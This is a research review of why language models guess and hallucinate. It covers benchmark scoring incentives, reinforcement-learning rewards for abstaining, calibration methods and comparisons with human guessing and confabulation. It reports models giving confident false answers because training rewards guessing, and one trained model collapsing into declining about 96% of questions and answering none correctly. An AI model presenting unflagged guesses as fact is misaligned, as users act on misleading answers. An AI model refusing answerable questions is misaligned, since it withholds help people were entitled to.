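Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect of scoring by giving two OpenAI models SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions twice. The first time, they didn't mention scoring. The second time, they told the models that only right answers would earn credit, so they should always make their best guess. The last column is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

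| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |

Without instructions, o4-mini is 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 1 per wrong answer puts GPT-5-mini ahead, as would any penalty above about 0.08. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy without instructions came from declining to answer, not from knowing less.

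When the prompt didn't mention scoring, GPT-5-mini mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong. It was right on 43% of the questions it answered. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every hundred but got only 6 more right, a success rate of about 9% on those extra questions.

### Telling models the penalty

In a larger experiment, Kalai and colleagues examined whether scoring discourages developers from reducing hallucinations. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA in February 2026. (*Reproducing the experiments*, a guide to the code, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) They added a consistency check, in which the model answers a question twice and judges whether the answers agree. It gives the first answer if they agree and declines to answer if they don't.

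The table shows the results when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The numbers of wrong and declined questions come from the published scores, so they could be off by a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right with check | Wrong with check | Declined with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
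| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed two to four wrong answers for every right one. But it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer trying to top an accuracy leaderboard would have a reason not to use it.

The researchers then used an open rubric, stating the scoring in the prompt. With a penalty of 1, the check raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46 to 55 points and GPT-5's from 18 to 30, with smaller gains for the other two models. With a penalty of zero, it raised each model's accuracy by 1 or 2 points.

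When the prompt told the models never to decline, as in that last result, the researchers replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The improvement shows that a second attempt can help a model guess, but it doesn't show that models stay as accurate when they decline because their answers disagree.

Stating the penalty changed the models' behaviour even without the check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4 scored 2 points when the prompt didn't mention scoring and 22 when it did, and GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18. In almost every comparison, models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose.

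The models still didn't decline often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, even though the instructions said to answer only if the chance of being right was above 75%.

Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence. But a model with accurate confidence could also get a negative score if it didn't apply the threshold. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and the remedies differ, since better calibration won't help a model that ignores the threshold.

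The researchers also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A chatbot usually has to infer how serious a mistake would be, and a wrong expansion of an acronym matters much less than a wrong weight limit for a lift. A model that does well with an open rubric can follow a stated rule, but it may still misjudge how much a mistake matters when answering an ordinary question.

### Whether the size of the penalty matters

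In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested the two explanations separately on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts used the open rubric from the *Nature* article. Some also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

At a threshold of 75%, that line raised the average share of questions the models declined from 20% to 91%. But when the prompt included the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the models declined slightly less often at the higher threshold, although the rule requires them to decline more often. Individual models declined up to 40% of the questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one.

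Moon then showed each model its own earlier answer and the probability that it was right, so the model didn't have to judge its own confidence. The model had to either give the answer or abstain. If the probability is 70%, for example, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04. They barely used the threshold even when given the probability, so poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation, at least for these small models.

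Results for larger models are mixed. Kumaran and colleagues' four models declined more often as the instructed threshold rose, though not always accurately. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models of varying ability answered almost every question even when the penalty was high enough that they should have declined most of them. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also describes leading models as effectively unaffected by penalties in the prompt. Those two studies used mostly reasoning problems, while Kalai and Kumaran's groups used SimpleQA. Models may be better at recognizing that they don't know a fact than at recognizing that they have made an error in a long solution, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

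A high rate of declining to answer is therefore weak evidence that a model weighs the risk of being wrong. The model may decline only because the prompt's wording makes "I abstain" an acceptable reply. Similarly, Llama-3-8B declined far more questions on *Know2Guess* after a small change to its instructions.

### Training copies of a model with different rewards

Researchers can test the incentive explanation more directly by changing the reward during training while keeping the model and questions the same. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with reinforcement learning in *TruthRL*. Their method samples several replies to each question, then trains the model to make replies with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

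One copy of the model got +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other got +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose the model replies to a question once with a wrong answer and once with "I don't know". Under the first reward, both replies score −1, so the model learns nothing. Under the second, "I don't know" scores above the average of the two and becomes more probable. If the other reply is right instead of wrong, "I don't know" scores below the average and becomes less probable.

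The researchers trained the models on questions from a dataset called CRAG and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B when it had no documents to consult. The figures for the other sets are averages. The last row shows a copy of the model trained on written examples, in which the answer was "I don't know" for every question the original model never got right in 256 attempts. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

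| Copy of the model | CRAG: right | Wrong | Declined | Other sets: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40% | 45% | 15% | 29% | 56% | 15% |
| Declining scores the same as a wrong answer | 43% | 57% | 0% | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| Declining scores between right and wrong | 39% | 16% | 45% | 28% | 22% | 50% |
| Examples of "I don't know" | 26% | 40% | 35% | 18% | 31% | 51% |

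With the first reward, the model stopped declining to answer, and with the second, it declined three times as often. The two copies started with the same knowledge, so this is strong evidence that rewards can cause a model to guess. Most of the extra caution was also justified. On the other question sets, the copy that always answered attempted about 50 more questions in every hundred than the cautious copy, but got only 6 more right.

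The drawback was greater on MuSiQue, the hardest set, whose questions require several steps. The cautious copy declined 76% of those questions and got 8% right, half as many as the copy that always answered.

Wei and colleagues also varied *r*, the reward for declining. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, an answer with probability *p* of being right scores 2*p* − 1 on average, so a model should answer only if *p* exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. These experiments used CRAG, with documents available to consult.

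| Reward for declining | Best threshold for answering | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 51% | 16% | 34% |

The model declined more questions as the reward for declining rose, as the incentive explanation predicts. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 made it decline about 10 more questions in every hundred and lose 6 right answers. It would have got about 63% of the extra declined questions right, which fits the 50–75% the rule predicts. The step from −0.5 to 0 fits less well, because the model would have got only about 13% of those extra questions right. At −0.5, it had therefore been guessing on questions it should have declined even under the lower threshold.

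The researchers conclude that a reward of 0 for declining is best, but that conclusion depends on their main score, right answers minus wrong ones, which also gives 0 points for declining. If declining were worth half a point, the copy trained with a reward of 0.5 would score about 52, against 49 for the copy trained with 0.

Training with the reward of 0 for declining also improved a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Its wrong answers fell from 29% to 21% on average across the four sets, while its right answers stayed at about 51%.

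### When a model learns to decline everything

The same kind of reward can also make a model decline far too often. In one of Wei and colleagues' experiments, a simple rule-based checker, rather than a language model, graded the answers during training. The resulting model declined to answer about 96% of the questions and got none right. A strict checker may mark right answers as wrong because of their wording, which would make answering seem worse than declining. *KARL* (2026) found that fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 could make a model decline too much early in training and never recover. Many of the model's groups of replies contained only wrong answers and admissions of ignorance, so declining always scored better in those groups.

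Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why it is difficult for a model that almost never answers to recover. Such a model rarely produces the right answers that training could reward. Developers often add a second force that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but this weakens too. In the simplest case, if the model answers with probability *s*, the reward's effect and this pull are both multiplied by *s*(1 − *s*). That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so both forces are about 25 times weaker in the second case.

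The collapse happens only if answering every question would lose points on average and the model's tendency to decline hard questions spreads to easy ones. It can look like progress, because the average reward starts below zero and rises towards zero as the model gives fewer answers. In tests, the penalty took no more than ten training steps to stop a 1.5-billion-parameter model from answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model eventually escaped the collapse.

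The training method can also cancel the chosen penalty for wrong answers. Many methods score each reply by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight replies decline and one answers. The answer scores √7, or about 2.65, if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. When answers are this rare, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1, and the model learns a confidence threshold of 50% even if the developer intended 90%.

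Newer methods adjust the reward to try to keep models from declining too many questions. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, initially sets the reward for declining at 1 minus the model's estimated chance of success, then lowers it if the model is declining too often overall. Declining a question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time would therefore earn at most 0.1. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

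Training has been less successful at making one model adapt to different penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* found that separate models, each trained for one penalty, outperformed a single model trained to handle several. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow stated thresholds, but it didn't consistently apply thresholds that were missing from its training, and adding one line to the prompt made it stop declining to answer.

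### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach lets the model answer every question but rewards it for giving an accurate estimate of its confidence. Ordinary post-training often makes calibration worse, as OpenAI found with GPT-4. *SupportCal* (2026) also found that pretrained models were often better calibrated than their post-trained versions.

The effect of post-training on calibration depends on the method. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared the pretrained Mistral 7B with a version fine-tuned on example replies and another that had also been trained to prefer some replies over others. Only the version with preference training was badly calibrated. Pretraining and fine-tuning on examples both use a kind of loss that favours accurate probabilities, but the preference training didn't. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*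 (2025), though, found that post-training improved calibration in Qwen3 models of several sizes.

The miscalibration caused by post-training is partly reversible. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small pretrained model as a guide to rescale GPT-4o's confidence. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy, called the expected calibration error, from 21 to 7 percentage points. After post-training, GPT-4o's confidence levels evidently still contained useful information about which answers were right, even though they were too high or too low.

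In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve calibration directly. Their model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and −*q*² if it is wrong. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence and 0.04 at 20%. A right answer earns 0.99 points at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 20%.

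A model scores highest on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is *p*, an honest report earns *p*² points on average, so answers that are more likely to be right earn more. Some other ways of scoring confidence would fail here, such as a logarithmic penalty. That penalty has no upper limit, so a model could do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence than by risking a large loss on a plausible answer.

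The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with several paragraphs of text, after removing some of the paragraphs needed for the answer. One copy got the new reward, and another got a reward only for right answers. They were almost equally accurate, at 62% and 63%, but the first had a calibration error of 3 points and the second had one of 37. Prompting the second copy to reason about its uncertainty reduced its error only to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from the reward, not the prompt.

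The benefit was smaller on unfamiliar tasks. Across six other question sets, the average calibration error was 40 points before training, 46 after training that rewarded only right answers, and 21 after training with the new reward. That error is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted one another.

This reward doesn't teach a model to decline, because even a poor guess earns a small reward on average if the model reports its confidence honestly. The chatbot, or the software around it, has to withhold answers when the confidence is below a chosen threshold. Che and colleagues recommend this arrangement because a model allowed to decline during training might stop producing the right answers it needs to learn from. A developer could also raise the threshold for medical questions without retraining the model.

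However, a confidence threshold needs accurate confidence scores in each new field. Moon applied thresholds to rescaled P(True) scores, which are based on a model's judgement of its own answers. A threshold of 50% worked well on the kinds of question used for the rescaling. But when Moon rescaled the scores using one set of trivia questions and applied the same rescaling to another, a threshold of 75% did worse than offering the model "I abstain" as a reply.

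### What incentives explain

The training experiments support Alexander's central claim that models guess because of what training rewards. They don't show that a model calculates the odds when it answers. If it did, it should change how often it guesses when told the penalty for a wrong answer, as students can when they know how an exam is marked. The small models in Moon's study barely changed, which suggests that rewards had given them a general tendency to answer or decline. "Rational" is therefore a better description of the policy that a reward favours than of how these models decide.

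The role of public tests is less certain. Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, but argue that they encourage developers to build models that guess. Developers publicize their results on many of the tests in the review, but they rarely disclose the rewards they use in training. GPT-5-mini is also a counterexample to any simple version of the argument, because OpenAI released it even though declining most SimpleQA questions lowered its accuracy.

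Incentives also can't explain every false answer. Pretrained models guess even before any training that rewards right answers, for the reasons given by the theorems on pretraining. And a penalty for errors can teach a model to withhold an answer only if something in the model distinguishes that answer from ones likely to be right. The cautious copy of Llama still answered 22% of the questions in the unfamiliar sets wrongly. Some of those answers may have been guesses that more training could remove, but others may have been ordinary mistakes, which no penalty would teach the model to withhold.

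## How people guess and admit ignorance, compared with models

People also guess when they don't know, and how often depends heavily on the setting. In one experiment, almost nobody skipped an exam question when wrong answers carried no penalty. In some surveys, up to 40% of people gave opinions on laws they had never heard of. But when researchers gave people and models the same flawed questions about videos, people declined to answer about twice as many as the best model did. Scott Alexander attributes people's restraint to shame, but the evidence for this is weak.

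### Guessing in exams

For *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2012) gave 406 people 20 multiple-choice history questions from practice tests for an American college entrance exam. Each question had four options, and people could skip any of them. A right answer earned one point, worth up to 50 cents. For a wrong answer, some participants lost a quarter of a point and others lost nothing. Everybody later had to answer all 20 questions, which gave Baldiga a measure of what each person knew.

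Of the 102 people who faced no penalty, 101 answered every question and the other skipped one. Alexander remembers taking the same approach at school, and it would also maximize a model's expected score on a test that gives no credit for "I don't know".

The 304 people who faced the penalty skipped an average of 2.3 questions each, although skipping lowered their expected scores. When a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, guessing raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above 20%, and a random choice from four options is right 25% of the time. The loss from skipping was small, since a random guess gained about 0.06 points on average, or 3 cents.

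Under the penalty, women skipped 2.8 questions on average and men 1.6. The difference remained when Baldiga compared people with similar knowledge, and women were about as confident in their answers as men. She measured participants' willingness to take risks by offering them a series of gambles with known odds. According to the published version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014), differences in that willingness explained less than half of the gap.

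In *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2019) found the same pattern in a much larger set of about 10,000 maths tests. A blank answer earned a point on half of the questions and nothing on the rest. Women left more questions blank than men when blanks earned a point, and this lowered their scores. People with the same knowledge can therefore differ in how willing they are to guess, much as models with the same accuracy do.

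These differences are a problem for examiners because they affect scores without reflecting knowledge. Some exams use "formula scoring", which sets the penalty for a wrong answer so that a random guess gains nothing on average. With five options, each wrong answer loses a quarter of a point. David Budescu and Maya Bar-Hillel argue in *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993) that a rational person who wants the highest score still has no reason to skip a question, because answering is always at least as good. But people can misjudge their chances or have other aims, and it is hard to write instructions that suit them all. Budescu and Bar-Hillel therefore recommend counting only right answers, which discourages everyone from leaving blanks.

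This is almost the opposite of what Kalai and colleagues recommend for testing models, but the two tests have different purposes. An exam measures what a student knows, and nobody else relies on the answers, so a wrong guess does little harm. Someone who asks a chatbot for the dose of a medicine may act on the reply, so a scoring rule that is fair to students can encourage dangerous guessing in a chatbot.

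### Opinions about things that don't exist

Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law that didn't exist, should be repealed. According to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019), a third of respondents gave a firm opinion, and Bishop called these replies "pseudo-opinions". The Huffington Post, which later repeated the experiment with the polling company YouGov, puts the figure at 20% to 40% across the group's surveys about fictitious or little-known laws.

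The wording of the question made a large difference. When Bishop's interviewers first gave people an explicit chance to say they had no opinion, only about one in ten expressed a view. The original question assumed that the Act existed, so anyone who hadn't heard of it had to contradict the interviewer or volunteer their ignorance. Llama 3 70B behaved similarly when Jung and Gonen's questions assumed that an invented thing existed.

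Pseudo-opinions usually have some reasoning behind them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people about two real but obscure bills, and found that many respondents had worked out a likely meaning from the name. Someone who hears "Monetary Control Act" might reasonably suppose that it would fight inflation, and support it for that reason. They are guessing what the law does, but their opinion of it can be sincere. A model makes a similar guess when it defines an invented medical term from its Latin and Greek parts.

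Psychologists study a related habit called overclaiming, or claiming to know of things that don't exist. In 2003 Delroy Paulhus and colleagues published a test in which people rate their familiarity with 150 names and terms, 30 of them invented. One score measures how well a person separates real items from invented ones, and another measures how readily the person claims familiarity with any item, real or invented. The first was related to intelligence and the second to self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself too favourably. Researchers studying models need the same two measures to distinguish caution from self-knowledge.

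People who consider themselves experts overclaim more. In one experiment from *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015), 100 people rated their knowledge of personal finance in general and of 15 financial terms. Three of the terms were made up, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more familiarity they claimed with the invented terms, and their actual knowledge did not explain this.

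Some of these people might only have wanted to look clever, so the researchers warned one group that the list would contain invented terms, which gave anyone trying to impress a reason to be careful. *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* (Fradera, 2015) reports that the warning made people more willing to say they had never heard of a term, but that self-rated experts still overclaimed more than others. The invented terms seem to have felt familiar to many of them. If so, their claims were ordinary mistakes rather than guesses, because they were confident in something false.

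A feeling of expertise can also cause overclaiming. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes an experiment in which some people took an easy quiz about famous American cities, some took a hard quiz about obscure places, and some took no quiz. The easy quiz made people feel that they knew geography well, and those who took it were more likely than the others to claim that they knew about non-existent places such as Cashmere, Oregon.

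Real lessons have a similar effect. INFORMS's *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do* (2025) describes two studies of students before and after an introductory course. After a semester, finance students claimed 56% more knowledge of invented financial terms, while students taking a different subject claimed 8% more. Psychology students still overclaimed more two years after their course. The researchers think an introductory course gives students a higher opinion of their own expertise and a framework into which unfamiliar terms seem to fit.

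Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, found that true experts overclaim less, even though people who merely think of themselves as experts overclaim more. A little knowledge can therefore be riskier than none, as Fan and colleagues' results also suggest for models. But rating a term as familiar is much easier than writing a false definition of it, and people and models may make similar errors for different reasons.

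### How people know that they don't know

People often have a useful sense of what is in their memory even when they can't recall it. In 1965 Joseph Hart asked people general-knowledge questions. When they couldn't recall an answer, he asked whether they felt they would recognize it, then gave them a multiple-choice version of the question. They did better on questions that gave them this "feeling of knowing", although the feeling was often wrong. The P(IK) score that Kadavath and colleagues trained models to produce is similar, because it also predicts success before the model answers.

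People can also quickly recognize when they know nothing about a question. Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey showed in 1981 that people take longer to say "I don't know" when they remember something relevant. In their experiments, people learned simple statements about who had what. Some explicitly said that a fact was unknown, such as whether John had a chair. People later took longer to say "I don't know" about these facts than about facts the statements had never mentioned.

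Glucksberg and McCloskey explained this as a search in two stages. People first search their memory quickly, and if they find nothing relevant, they say "I don't know" at once. If they find something, they check whether it answers the question. The first stage works well for questions about wholly unfamiliar things, but it can't settle questions about half-familiar ones, so people have to rely on the slower second stage. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false answer about Andrej Karpathy's papers shows a comparable weakness.

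People who doubt an answer still have to decide whether to give it. Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith studied this decision in 1996. Their participants first had to answer every general-knowledge question and rate the chance that each answer was right. They then went through the questions again and could leave out any answer. The penalty for a wrong answer was equal to the reward for a right one for some participants, and ten times the reward for others.

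The best confidence thresholds for these penalties are 50% and about 91%. People volunteered the answers they were confident in and withheld the rest, and they set a higher threshold when the penalty was larger. This made the answers they gave more accurate, but they also withheld some right ones. In another experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith used questions on which people's confidence tends to be misleading. For example, many people are sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Withholding doubtful answers helped much less on these questions, because people had little doubt about many of their wrong answers.

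Kumaran and colleagues' experiment on models had the same two phases, so the results are easy to compare. People's choices followed their confidence very closely, whereas GPT-4o did only slightly better than it would have by declining at random. People also adjusted to the penalty more reliably than the small models in Moon's study.

People can also give a false answer from memory without feeling any doubt. Some people with brain damage confabulate, meaning they recount false memories and believe them. One common cause is Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder that can follow years of heavy drinking and a lack of vitamin B1. A patient who has spent weeks in hospital might describe going to the office yesterday.

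Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues observed something similar in the 1970s in patients whose surgeons had disconnected the two hemispheres of their brains. They showed a chicken's claw to one patient's left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right. When he pointed to matching pictures, his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, chose a shovel. Asked why, he said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere hadn't seen the snow, so it had no access to the real reason, but he answered without hesitation.

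Even healthy people may be unaware of a difference in their brains between true and false memories. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten cites two brain-imaging studies in which people endorsed both kinds of memory as true, although their brain activity differed between the two. Some signals in models may be similar, since a probe can separate right answers from wrong ones even when the model's replies don't.

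### People and models on the same questions

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the clearest direct comparison in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*. They used questions that someone might ask a household robot, to be answered from videos of indoor spaces. In a preliminary survey, 50 people wrote 500 questions about such videos, and about a third were unclear or impossible to answer. The main test has 1,636 questions that a robot should decline and 1,636 that it can answer. The table shows how often people and two of the six models declined questions in the first group.

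| Problem with the question | Example | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The video lacks the information | "Who put the vase on the table?" | 52% | 86% | 99% |
| Someone would have to touch or open something | What is inside a closed box | 25% | 61% | 99% |
| The premise is false | What a teddy bear is made of, when there isn't one | 13% | 40% | 94% |
| The description fits several things | "What is on the white cabinet?", when there are several | 4% | 4% | 89% |
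| The answer is a matter of taste | "Is the painting on the wall beautiful?" | 13% | 15% | 75% |
| All questions that should be declined | | 22% | 43% | 91% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as well as people when the video lacked the information needed to answer. It did worst when a question had several possible meanings. For example, if someone asked about "the cabinet" and there were two, a person would ask which one they meant. Some of this gap may come from failing to detect objects in the video rather than from a tendency to answer when it should decline, since a model that misses the second cabinet can't recognize that the question is ambiguous.

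The instructions also matter. When the researchers added a general instruction about declining, a small Qwen model declined 76% of the flawed questions, up from 29%. But the published figures imply that it also declined about 58% of the answerable questions, up from 9%, so it became more cautious without getting better at telling the two kinds apart. People's 91% is impressive, but we can't tell whether they were too cautious without knowing what share of the answerable questions they declined.

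Some replies that count as failures aren't bad. For example, people answered a quarter of the questions about taste, but a person who calls a painting beautiful isn't claiming knowledge they lack. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. In *EarthRecord*, which also tests models on images, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol declined nearly all of the unanswerable questions.

Trent Cash and colleagues compared people's confidence with that of chatbots in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025). The tasks included trivia, identifying sketches, and predicting the winners of American football games and Oscars. Before each task, participants estimated how well they would do, and afterwards they estimated how well they had done. People and chatbots were both overconfident, often to a similar degree.

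The main difference was that after the task, people tended to lower their estimates if they had done badly, but the chatbots often didn't. In the most extreme case, Google's Gemini identified fewer than one of 20 sketches on average, but then estimated that it had got about 14 right. A person who struggles with one sketch after another notices the difficulty and can use it as evidence of a low score. The study tested chatbots that are now old and covered only estimates of overall scores, so it provides little evidence about how well current models can judge a single answer.

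### Whether shame explains the missing essays

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, Alexander argues that students guess on multiple-choice questions but don't invent essays because they would be ashamed to. Baldiga's results strongly support the first half of this claim. The second half is harder to test, because essays differ from multiple-choice questions in several ways besides shame.

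Effort alone, without any sense of shame, could explain why students don't write the essay in his example. If a made-up essay has a one-in-a-million chance of being right and takes half an hour to write, a student would have to write continuously for about 57 years to expect one success. A guess on a multiple-choice question takes a few seconds and is right about one time in four. But little discourages a model from giving a long answer unless its training penalizes length.

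Alexander's short-answer example is better evidence for shame. If "Thomas Edison" is right for one inventor question in ten and takes two seconds to write, he could have gained a point for every 20 seconds of effort on average, yet he never guessed it. Effort doesn't explain that, but shame might. Habit or a belief that guessing was improper could also explain it, and the example is one person's memory of his own behaviour.

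Students also invent more than Alexander suggests. Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten remembers fellow students who padded five-to-ten-page term papers with guesses, generalities and loosely related facts. Professors often passed these papers if enough of the points were correct. This suggests that students will bluff at length when it is likely to earn marks. But they seem to have been careful to stay vague where they knew little, whereas a model is more likely to supply an exact title, author and year.

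The available evidence suggests that people guess more when somebody is watching or judging them. Jon Krosnick and colleagues reported in 2002 that people chose "no opinion" more often when they answered in secret than when they answered aloud. Bishop, too, attributed pseudo-opinions to social pressure. Shame at being wrong is therefore probably not the main restraint on guessing. Admitting ignorance can also be embarrassing, and in an interview that embarrassment may be stronger than the fear of saying something foolish.

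In her experiment, Baldiga told some participants that their questions came from a real college entrance exam and explained how colleges use the scores. She expected this to make the test feel more like a high-pressure exam. Under the same penalty, these participants skipped 1.6 questions on average, compared with 2.9 for the others. They may have remembered advice about how to take such exams, but being judged didn't make them skip more questions.

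Reputation is a different explanation from shame because it concerns what other people will do later. People soon stop asking someone who answers everything confidently and is often wrong. Reputation is a plausible explanation among colleagues and friends, but it can't explain much in Baldiga's laboratory, where people worked alone at computers and never learned how the others had done. They still skipped questions when a wrong answer lost them a quarter of a point.

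Memory may explain why students leave essays unwritten, which the other accounts do not. Unlike a question with four options, an essay question supplies no possible answers. If Glucksberg and McCloskey are right, a student who knows nothing about the cotton gin finds nothing in a first search of memory and has to invent every detail deliberately. A model produces a fluent continuation whether or not it has learned the facts, unless something in it favours declining. Invention would therefore be much easier for a model than for a healthy person, though nobody has tested this explanation for unwritten essays.

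Penalties have the best experimental support of these explanations. *Shut Up And Guess*, a blog post about exam strategy, describes a student who refused on principle to guess in an exam that deducted points for wrong answers, but guessed readily in a later exam without a penalty. The writer concluded that he had been afraid of losing points all along. A single anecdote proves little, but this one matches how Baldiga's participants behaved. There is also some evidence that effort matters. Krosnick and colleagues found that people who put little effort into a survey were more likely to choose "no opinion".

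Shame could still matter in some classrooms. Researchers could test this by asking short-answer questions with no penalty for wrong answers and telling only some participants that others would read their replies. If shame makes people leave blanks, those who expect readers should leave more of them. For now, Alexander is right that people and models both guess when wrong answers aren't penalized, but shame isn't needed to explain the difference between them.

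### What to call a false answer

People disagree about what to call these errors partly because each name implies something different about the speaker's state of mind.

| Name | What it implies about the speaker | False answers it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Perceives something that isn't there | None closely, but most people know the term |
| Confabulation | Fills a gap and believes the result | Confident errors about half-familiar subjects |
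| Bullshit | Doesn't care whether the statement is true | Replies from a model that has only been pretrained |
| Lie | Believes the statement is false and wants others to accept it | Replies that conceal a better answer |
| Guess | Has little confidence in the answer but gives it anyway | Answers that change when someone repeats the question |

Alexander dislikes the word "hallucination" because it makes models sound mad or incomprehensible. It also suggests a fault in perception, but a model that invents a birthday hasn't misperceived anything. Models are generally less confident in wrong answers than in right ones, so one reader goes too far in defending the term by saying that a model "believes" its false answers as much as its true ones. The best argument for keeping the word is that it covers both guesses and ordinary mistakes, so people can use it before they know which one they have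 found.

Several readers prefer the term "confabulation", which describes a fluent, false answer without assuming an intention to deceive. One quotes the memory researchers Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch, who define it as "honest lying". But patients who confabulate believe what they say and may cling to it when shown the truth, whereas a model's answer to an obscure question often changes between attempts. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for these changeable answers, so the word now has nearly opposite implications in medicine and computer science. Another reader objects that people confabulate out of a need to make sense of their own past, which a model doesn't have.

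In reply to the discussion, Alexander said that an earlier draft of his essay had a comparison with memory disorders as well as the one with exams. He dropped the memory comparison because he couldn't see how training would encourage that kind of error. Kang and colleagues' experiments suggest one way, since fine-tuning a model to answer unfamiliar questions doesn't require it to register that it is guessing.

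The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined "bullshit" as speech by someone who is indifferent to the truth, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply the term to chatbots because their basic task is to produce convincing text. This description fits pretraining fairly well but fits Wei and colleagues' cautious copy of Llama less well, since what that model says depends at least partly on whether the answer is likely to be true.

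Calling an answer a lie requires the strongest evidence, because a liar believes that a statement is false and wants someone else to believe it. Claude 3.5 Haiku naming a random sport for Michael Batkin doesn't meet that standard. The reasoning model s1.1 came closer in the ladder problem, but it wrote down the flaw in its reasoning rather than hiding it. Alexander therefore had a good reason to give up the word, although models could lie in other situations.

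"Guess" is the most accurate word for a low-confidence answer, but it doesn't describe how the answer is presented. A student who guesses on a multiple-choice exam doesn't mislead the examiner, who knows that some answers are guesses. If a friend says "1 March, but I'm only guessing", the listener knows to check. A chatbot's user usually gets no such warning, so the same date without the qualification can mislead them, even if the model doesn't intend to.

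### How far the likeness goes

The form of a question strongly affects how both people and models answer. People gave far fewer pseudo-opinions when they were explicitly offered the chance to have no opinion, and Llama-3-8B declined far more questions after a small change to its instructions. However, Krosnick and colleagues concluded that a "no opinion" option may also discourage people from reporting opinions they really have, and Wu and colleagues' prompt similarly made a model withhold answers it could have given.

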